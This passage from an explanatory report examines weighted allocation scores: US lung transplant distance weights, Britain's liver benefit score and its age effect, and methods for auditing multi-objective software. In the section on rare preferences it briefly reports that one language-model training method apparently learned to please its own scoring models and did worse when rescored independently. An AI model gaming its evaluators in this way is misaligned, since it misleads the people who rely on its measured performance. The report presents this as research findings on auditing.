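Because the board used its emergency procedure, the public could not comment before the vote. The new weights were due to take effect on 7 May 2026, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation. The comment period ran from 20 May to 3 July, according to OPTN (2026). Sinha argued that a change that took almost six months to introduce can't have been an emergency. Some of that time presumably went on reprogramming the software, but a six-week comment period would still have fitted into it.

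The Lung Transplant Foundation said nearly 350 people used its website to send comments, many of which share the same paragraphs. The number shows that patients care about the issue, but the more specific comments are better evidence of what might go wrong.

Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a laboratory that matches donors with patients, pointed out on OPTN's page that nobody had published modelling for patients with many antibodies, who depend more than others on distant donors. Suppose half of all donors suit one patient but only one in 20 suits another. The second patient needs ten times as many donors to have the same number of suitable ones. If donors are spread evenly, the search has to reach about 3.2 times as far (for example, 630 miles instead of 200). A heavier penalty on distance therefore disadvantages the second patient much more, even though the same formula applies to both.

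One example is people with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that can destroy the lungs and also causes severe bleeding, which doctors treat with platelet transfusions. Donna Appell, commenting for a patient network, explained that the transfusions make patients more likely to develop antibodies and so harder to match.

Two directors of a lung transplant programme in Florida were concerned about older patients with scarred lungs, who already lose points because they are not expected to live as long after a transplant, and who may also depend on lungs from far away. They also argued that the score need not discourage hospitals that are willing to travel, because those that aren't can already use filters to decline distant offers.

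Sinha noted that nobody had modelled the three changes to the blood-type rules together: the loss of identical-type priority, the correction, and the cut from 5 to 4.72. Each change may look small compared with the rules it replaced, while their total effect goes unmeasured.

OPTN says the change should shorten journeys, make lungs simpler to place and improve compliance, but acknowledges that it will not completely end out-of-sequence offers. At the November meeting, board members discussed whether the recent fall would last or was only a response to being watched. That is a reasonable worry, though waiting a few months would have helped to answer it.

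In July 2026, LifeLink of Florida, an organ procurement organisation, asked the board to explain why it had departed from the committee's recommendation and how it would watch for harm. LifeLink has to place organs quickly, so it stands to gain from shorter journeys. Darren Lahrman, who signed its comment, is also listed as a board member at the November meeting.

### What the new weights do to the ranking

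Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University recalculated the rankings with the new weights, using records of 3,917 adult patients at 61 transplant centres. RT, a publication for respiratory therapists, reports that 23.9% of the patients who ranked in the top ten under the old weights fell out of it under the new ones. Patients with type O blood were among those who lost the most.

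Before the new weights, centres in the West already had access to 30% fewer suitable lung donors than centres in the Midwest, after allowing for distance. The new weights reduced the effective supply in every region and widened the differences between regions.

These are recalculated rankings, and a patient who drops from ninth to twelfth may still get lungs a little later. Someone else also moves into the top ten for each person who falls out. The 23.9% shows that the change was much more than a technical adjustment, but it doesn't measure how many more people will die. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare the patients who moved down with those who replaced them, and then check actual death rates.

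The public can't yet check whether the change achieves its purpose either. According to OPTN (2026), a board member asked in June 2026 for a public dashboard of out-of-sequence offers by organ, and HRSA said it was still working on one. The dashboard would help people judge the new lung weights. At the same meeting, another member said no new comments on the lung policy had appeared since 22 May. An error on the web page had hidden the later comments.

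The change was still temporary when comments closed in July. It expires in about May 2027, a year after it took effect, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. Out-of-sequence offers had already fallen before the vote, so even if they stay low until then, the new weights may not be the reason.

### Britain's liver score and the five-year horizon

Britain's National Health Service began ranking adults for livers by a transplant benefit score in March 2018. The scheme matches patients nationally instead of regionally. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says that it was expected to gain more years of life from the available livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The score has one objective, so there are no weights to balance against each other:

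benefit = predicted days alive with a transplant − predicted days alive without one.

But both predictions stop after five years, and that limit can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without it and ten with it. The younger patient gains 27 years and the older one nine. If the formula counts only the first five years, both patients have five years with a transplant, so the younger one appears to gain two years and the older one four. The younger patient moves ahead only if the formula counts more than 12 years.

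A modelling study published in 2024 used records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh to measure the effect of age. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers combined these records with synthetic data and calculated the scores. The figures are medians, in days.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
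|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients' livers were no worse by any of the three standard measures of severity, yet their median score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference comes from the prediction of survival without a transplant. The five-year limit prevents younger patients from making up the difference by living longer after a transplant. Five years is 1,826 days, so a younger patient with the median prediction of 861 days without a transplant can score at most 965, well below the older patients' median, even if a transplant guaranteed survival for the full five years.

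Many younger patients would have to become extremely ill before their score was high enough to make an organ offer likely. Some older patients could reach that score before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant. The scoring systems in the United States and in the Eurotransplant group of European countries did not favour either age group.

The prediction of survival without a transplant could also be wrong. The researchers warned of short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data. For example, if the sickest young patients in the old records got livers quickly, few of them would have died waiting, and a model based on those records might overestimate how long young patients survive without a transplant. The study calculated scores for patients from one unit and did not track who received a liver, so it can't show how many younger people died because of the formula.

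There is still a serious case for the scheme. After it began, death rates on the waiting list became equal across age groups, and short-term deaths fell. Older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting, so part of the shift towards them corrected an earlier disadvantage. The scheme is easier to defend as a way to prevent deaths in the next few months than as a way to gain the most years of life, because the formula doesn't count most of the years a young patient stands to gain.

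The longer record is mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme began, 10% to 11% of adults who joined the list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted transplants during this period, which makes the comparison less reliable. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

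The same report shows that much of the allocation lies outside the score. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to hospitals, which choose the patient. About one in ten of the other livers goes at random to a separate list for patients with less common reasons for a transplant. Only 35% of the offers in the first 90 months were to named patients. A younger patient with a low score can therefore still get a liver, though this depends partly on the hospital.

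### How long the corrections took

In September 2019 an update to NHS Blood and Transplant's kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally altered how many patients appeared in the liver rankings, and staff fixed the fault after eight days. In October 2022 the service updated the survival estimates behind the liver score. The new models for patients without cancer included whether the patient was in hospital, and in May 2023, after discussion in a monitoring committee, the service set that factor to zero. One possible reason is that being in hospital depends on a doctor's decision as well as how ill the patient is.

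None of the changes listed in the 2025 review extends the five-year horizon. Publishing the weights made it possible to calculate how strongly the score favours age, but the study that did so appeared six years after the launch, when people already knew that livers had moved from younger to older patients. The study reported that both patients and clinicians had found the effect of age hard to understand.

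| Problem | Who identified it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Type O patients received fewer lungs after the new score | OPTN's monitoring | New points for blood type in under seven months |
| Type O patients fell further behind other patients | The lung committee's review of two years of data | A lower weight on blood type |
| Being in hospital affected the liver score | The liver scheme's monitoring committee | Factor set to zero within eight months |
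| The liver score favours older patients | Researchers using Edinburgh records | No longer horizon by October 2025 |

By October 2025, type O patients had the maximum points for blood type, so nobody could have learned from the weights that they had fallen further behind. This became clear only when someone compared how many patients of each type received lungs. The liver score's five-year horizon is even easier to miss because it isn't a weight. Its designers had to stop counting at some point, but stopping at five years had an effect like that of a large weight on age.

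Because the weights were public, opponents could see exactly how much the US board had raised the weight on distance and calculate who would lose. Patients whose requests went through UnitedHealthcare's sorting model had no such information until a Senate inquiry obtained the documents. But publishing the weights did not stop the board from giving an operational objective more weight. The board did so against the advice of its own experts and without first asking the patients whose places in the queue would change.

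A public formula can also stay wrong for years when nobody with authority corrects it. For example, the race multiplier that delayed Black patients' kidney transplants was in a public formula for 13 years before the transplant network barred it.

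## What must an audit of trade-offs check, and how can it mislead?

The system that Liu and colleagues built sets new weights at every step, so they can't be set out in a published table as the lung weights are. To check a system like this, an auditor needs a log of its decisions.

Each entry should record the facts the software received about every patient in the comparison, the weights it used, its recommendation, what staff did, any reason they gave for an override, and what happened to the patients. An auditor can then distinguish three faults that produce the same outcome. Suppose a hospital has approved the urgency-led weights from the three-patient example (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), under which patient A should get the bed, but patient B gets it.

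| Weights in the log | A's urgency in the log | A's total | B's total | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.425, 0.275, 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.578 | 0.585 | Wrong weights |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.58 | Right weights, badly carried out |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.58 | Wrong data |

In the top row, the software followed its weights, but the hospital had not approved those weights. In the middle row, the totals put A first, so either a program error or a person gave the bed to B, and the override field shows which. In the bottom row, the log entries all agree, so the auditor can find the fault only by comparing the log with an outside record, such as the nurse's notes, which show that A's urgency was really 0.9.

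An auditor couldn't identify any of these faults from the outcome alone. Patient A might recover without the bed, or might have died even with it. Over many decisions, an auditor can use outcomes to check whether the risk scores are calibrated, but the check has to include the patients who were passed over.

In a simulation of such logging, Alu and colleagues also recorded the time and the model version. The version matters because an update can suddenly change a system's behaviour. They recommend a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, with digital signatures that would expose tampering.

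### Why the weights are not enough

In the earlier example, halving the throughput scale under the throughput-led weights reverses the order of A, B and C. An auditor who compared the weights before and after would find no difference, although the change has the same effect as cutting the throughput weight from 0.40 to 0.20. The log must therefore state what 0 and 1 mean on each scale. The US lung network changed its distance scale and its distance weight together, so the weights alone don't fully describe that change either.

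An auditor also needs to know how widely the scores vary among the patients who are competing. A rough measure of an objective's influence is

influence = weight × spread of scores.

Suppose the urgency-led weights apply on a day when every patient's urgency lies between 0.80 and 0.85, while throughput runs from 0.1 to 1. Urgency can change a patient's total by at most 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and throughput can change it by up to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Throughput has about seven times the influence of urgency, although its published weight is less than half of urgency's.

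That may be fine, since something else has to decide between patients who are equally urgent. But it is a fault if the patients differ in urgency and the scale doesn't show it. In the Boston emergency records, most patients were at two of the five triage levels. If a formula took its urgency scores from those levels, the scores would vary little, whatever weight the hospital gave them.

The same problem can arise during training. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) discuss a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers, marking the one with the higher weighted total of scores as better. They point out that unless the objectives share a scale, the score that varies most determines which answer is marked as better.

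### Does changing the weights change the behaviour?

Raising an objective's weight always gives it more influence in a points formula, but may not in learned software. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines controllability as the degree to which a change in the weights produces the intended change in behaviour.

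To measure it, they ran a trained agent under 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. For each objective, they ranked the sets by the weight given to that objective and again by how much of it the agent achieved, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that more weight always brought more of the objective, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that more weight always brought less. They tested agents on three video games.

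| Game | Correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | combinations 0.87, dropping pieces quickly 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Snake | avoiding death 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |
| Team battle game | experience points 0.74, avoiding death 0.52, towers 0.06 |

The weights worked as labelled in Tetris. In Snake, raising the weight on corpses usually made the player achieve less of that objective, and the researchers suspect a badly designed reward. In the battle game, the weight on towers had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues were similarly surprised that their agent survived for the shortest time when they put all the weight on safety.

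The usual scores for such software can miss this. One of them, expected utility, was 1.69 for the battle-game agent that received weights and 2.31 for an agent that never received any, because the second agent played better. The score is also based on whichever of an agent's results best suits each set of weights, whether or not the agent would have produced that result when given those weights.

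Rank correlation can also mislead because it ignores the size of changes. If missed emergencies fell steadily from 50 to 49 a year as the weight on safety rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the correlation would be perfect even though the control was nearly useless. An auditor should therefore report how much the results changed as well as their order.

A log can also mislead just after the weights change. When the researchers switched the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, the agent changed its play after a short delay, and they attribute this delay to the network's memory of earlier steps. Log entries made during the delay would pair the new weights with behaviour that still followed the old ones.

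A hospital could test controllability without affecting anyone's care by running the same stored patient records through the software with several sets of weights and recording how the order changes.

### Settings that no longer work

A hospital that buys software with adjustable weights expects it to work at every setting. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied a training shortcut that can leave much of the range of settings useless. After each attempt, the training program replaces the weights the software was given with weights that match what it achieved.

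Their example is a simulated hopping robot that has to balance speed against energy use. When it falls over after a few steps, the program records that result as though someone had requested it. After many such records, the program learns to value only the few trade-offs it happened to reach. The researchers call this preference coverage collapse.

The researchers tried the shortcut with four training methods on nine simulated control tasks. It made results worse in 19 of the 36 combinations and better in one, with no clear difference in the other 16. They counted a set of weights as abandoned if the system performed less than 90% as well there as one trained without the shortcut. In the 19 harmed combinations, the systems abandoned an average of 69% of the possible weights. If a hospital could choose from 100 settings in such a system, about 69 would work noticeably worse than they should.

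Blending the two sets of weights, three-quarters from the request and one-quarter from the result, cut the abandoned share to 6% and repaired 16 of the 19 combinations. Using the shortcut on only some records may also be harmless. On the one task where the researchers varied the proportion, replacing the weights in half of the records did no damage, but replacing them in all of the records did severe damage.

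Counting the different trade-offs a system offers was a much poorer guide to the damage. In one of the worst cases, the system still offered varied trade-offs but had become worse at all of them, so an auditor who checked only that the settings gave different results would have passed it.

The standard version of the shortcut also turned negative scores into zeros before calculating the new weights. On four tasks where energy use counted as a negative score, between 86% and 100% of the new weights were uninformative. This matters for medicine because designers often record harms, such as missed emergencies, as negative scores. Turning those scores into zeros would remove the harms from the weights the system learns from.

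### Averages that hide a rare preference

Software can also perform badly under some weights because they were rare in training. Designers usually maximise the average result over the weights they expect people to use. Suppose 95% of the training examples use a hospital's ordinary weights and 5% use its weights for a surge. A change that improves the ordinary results by one point raises the average as long as it lowers the surge results by less than 19 points.

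Lee and colleagues trained a language model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method keeps shifting the training towards whichever weights the model currently handles worst, instead of fixing the mix of weights in advance. They compared methods by their worst result across 11 settings. On questions that test harmlessness against helpfulness, their model scored 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method and 0.32 for one that trains on a fixed mix of weights. On summarising, a competing method had a better worst result.

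The competing methods also differ in other ways, so the mix can't explain all of these gaps. Better evidence comes from running the paper's own method with three fixed mixes. The mix concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness. A designer can't easily tell in advance which settings will do badly under a fixed mix, so an auditor has to test the rare ones directly, which for a hospital could include the settings for a mass-casualty event.

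Their work also shows two ways to misread an audit. A small gap between the best-served and worst-served settings does not establish fairness, because a model that ignores the weights can have a small gap too. An audit can also mislead if it uses the same scoring models as training. When Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with scoring models that had not been used in training, one competing method did far worse than before, apparently because it had learned to produce answers that the original models scored highly. A triage system trained on predicted risk could pass an audit based on the same predictions for the same reason.

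This work on controllability, coverage and rare preferences used video games, simulated control tasks and a language model's answers, and involved no patients. It shows that a system's behaviour can differ from its stated weights, but how often this happens in medical software is unknown.

### Auditing the weights or the results

An audit of results compares what happened to different groups of patients, whatever the weights were. It can detect harm from a bad proxy or an omitted objective, which an audit of weights can miss. But it needs many patients. If a group includes 20 urgent patients and the software's true detection rate for that group is 80%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 65% to 95% by chance alone. And by the time the audit finds a problem, some patients have already come to harm.

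Alu and colleagues combined both kinds of audit in their simulation of returns to hospital, which had a built-in difference between men and women. Each artificial record gave a patient's age, body mass index, sex and whether they had another illness. They trained their simple and complex models on 700 of these records and tested them on the other 300. They call their approach provenance-based because the log traces each decision back to the data and model that produced it.

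For the simple model, the log listed how much each fact raised or lowered a patient's score, so an auditor could see that being male lowered every man's score by the same amount. Switching female patients near the threshold to male changed 53 of 95 decisions. The complex model combined 100 decision trees, and the same switch changed 31 of 78 decisions. Its log was complete, recording the patient's path through every tree, but it could still be hard to read because no single number showed how much sex counted.

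When the researchers removed sex from the simple model, the gap between the shares of women and men it selected fell from 17.4 percentage points to 8.9. They attribute the remaining gap to other facts that served as proxies for sex. This often happens with real patients, but their description of the artificial records mentions no link between sex and the other facts. With only 300 test patients, chance is at least as good an explanation.

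They also varied the strength of the built-in sex effect from −0.10 to −0.80 and reported that the audit detected bias at all five strengths. They never tried an effect of zero, so the simulation can't show whether the audit would clear a fair system. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the simple model overestimated the effect every time, learning −0.44 when the true effect was −0.10 and −1.22 when it was −0.80. A straight line through the five results predicts that the model would learn an effect of about −0.36 when the true effect is zero. One possible cause is a chance imbalance that recurred because every run used the same random seed. Running the simulation with no sex effect and several seeds would settle the question.

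The gap in detection between women and men was a poor guide to the strength of the built-in effect. The gap was 35 points when the effect was −0.20 but only 20 points when the effect was −0.50. Alu and colleagues attribute this to the yes-or-no threshold that turns scores into decisions, though chance could also explain much of it. A hospital that ranked its tools by the size of such gaps might fix the wrong one first.

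A result that isn't statistically significant can also mislead, by making a model look fair. The complex model's gap of 5.5 points could easily have been due to chance, and the researchers sensibly suggest more monitoring. When they split the same records in five other ways, the average gap was 13.3 points, with a confidence interval from −3.9 to 30.6. That range includes both no gap and a very large one, so it gives a hospital little reason to call the model fair.

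### Who does the checking

A developer can inspect the code but has a product to sell. A hospital has the patients' records but benefits from full clinics and quick bed turnover. Outside researchers have less to gain from a good result, but they depend on developers and hospitals for access to the code and records.

Alu and colleagues point out that a log could help a hospital defend itself against a claim of discrimination, but could also prove that the hospital knew about a bias and did nothing. A hospital that fears a lawsuit may therefore prefer not to keep a log.

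Hospitals can't audit a tool properly if they don't know what it predicts or which data it uses. In the United States, the federal HTI-1 rule required some developers to give them this information. It set conditions for certified health-record software, which supports care in more than 96% of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. The rule's stated purpose was to let clinicians judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid and safe.

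HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what developers had to disclose by the end of 2024, including who paid for a predictive tool, its intended use, the uses it was not designed for, its training and test data, and whether it uses demographic data. A hospital could learn from these disclosures, for example, that a score predicts cost. The duty covered only predictive tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so it did not apply to tools that hospitals built themselves.

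From 28 December 2026, a new rule called HTI-5 will remove all of these disclosure requirements for predictive tools, along with the duty to manage the tools' risks, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published the rule on 28 October. ONC dropped many of the other cuts it had proposed but kept these.

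Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that when ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. But the people who choose and audit a tool most need the description of its training data, and they can use it even if busy doctors never open it. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were.

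National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, medical device rules and anti-discrimination laws. Hospitals therefore still have a legal duty to look for tools that use race or sex, even though developers lose a duty to tell them about that use.

A hospital can restore some of that access by writing it into the contract when it buys a tool. It could also ask for the weights, the scale for each objective, a log entry for every decision, and permission to rerun the tool on stored patient records under different weights, none of which the HTI-1 items covered. A large hospital group is more likely to get those terms than a small rural hospital.
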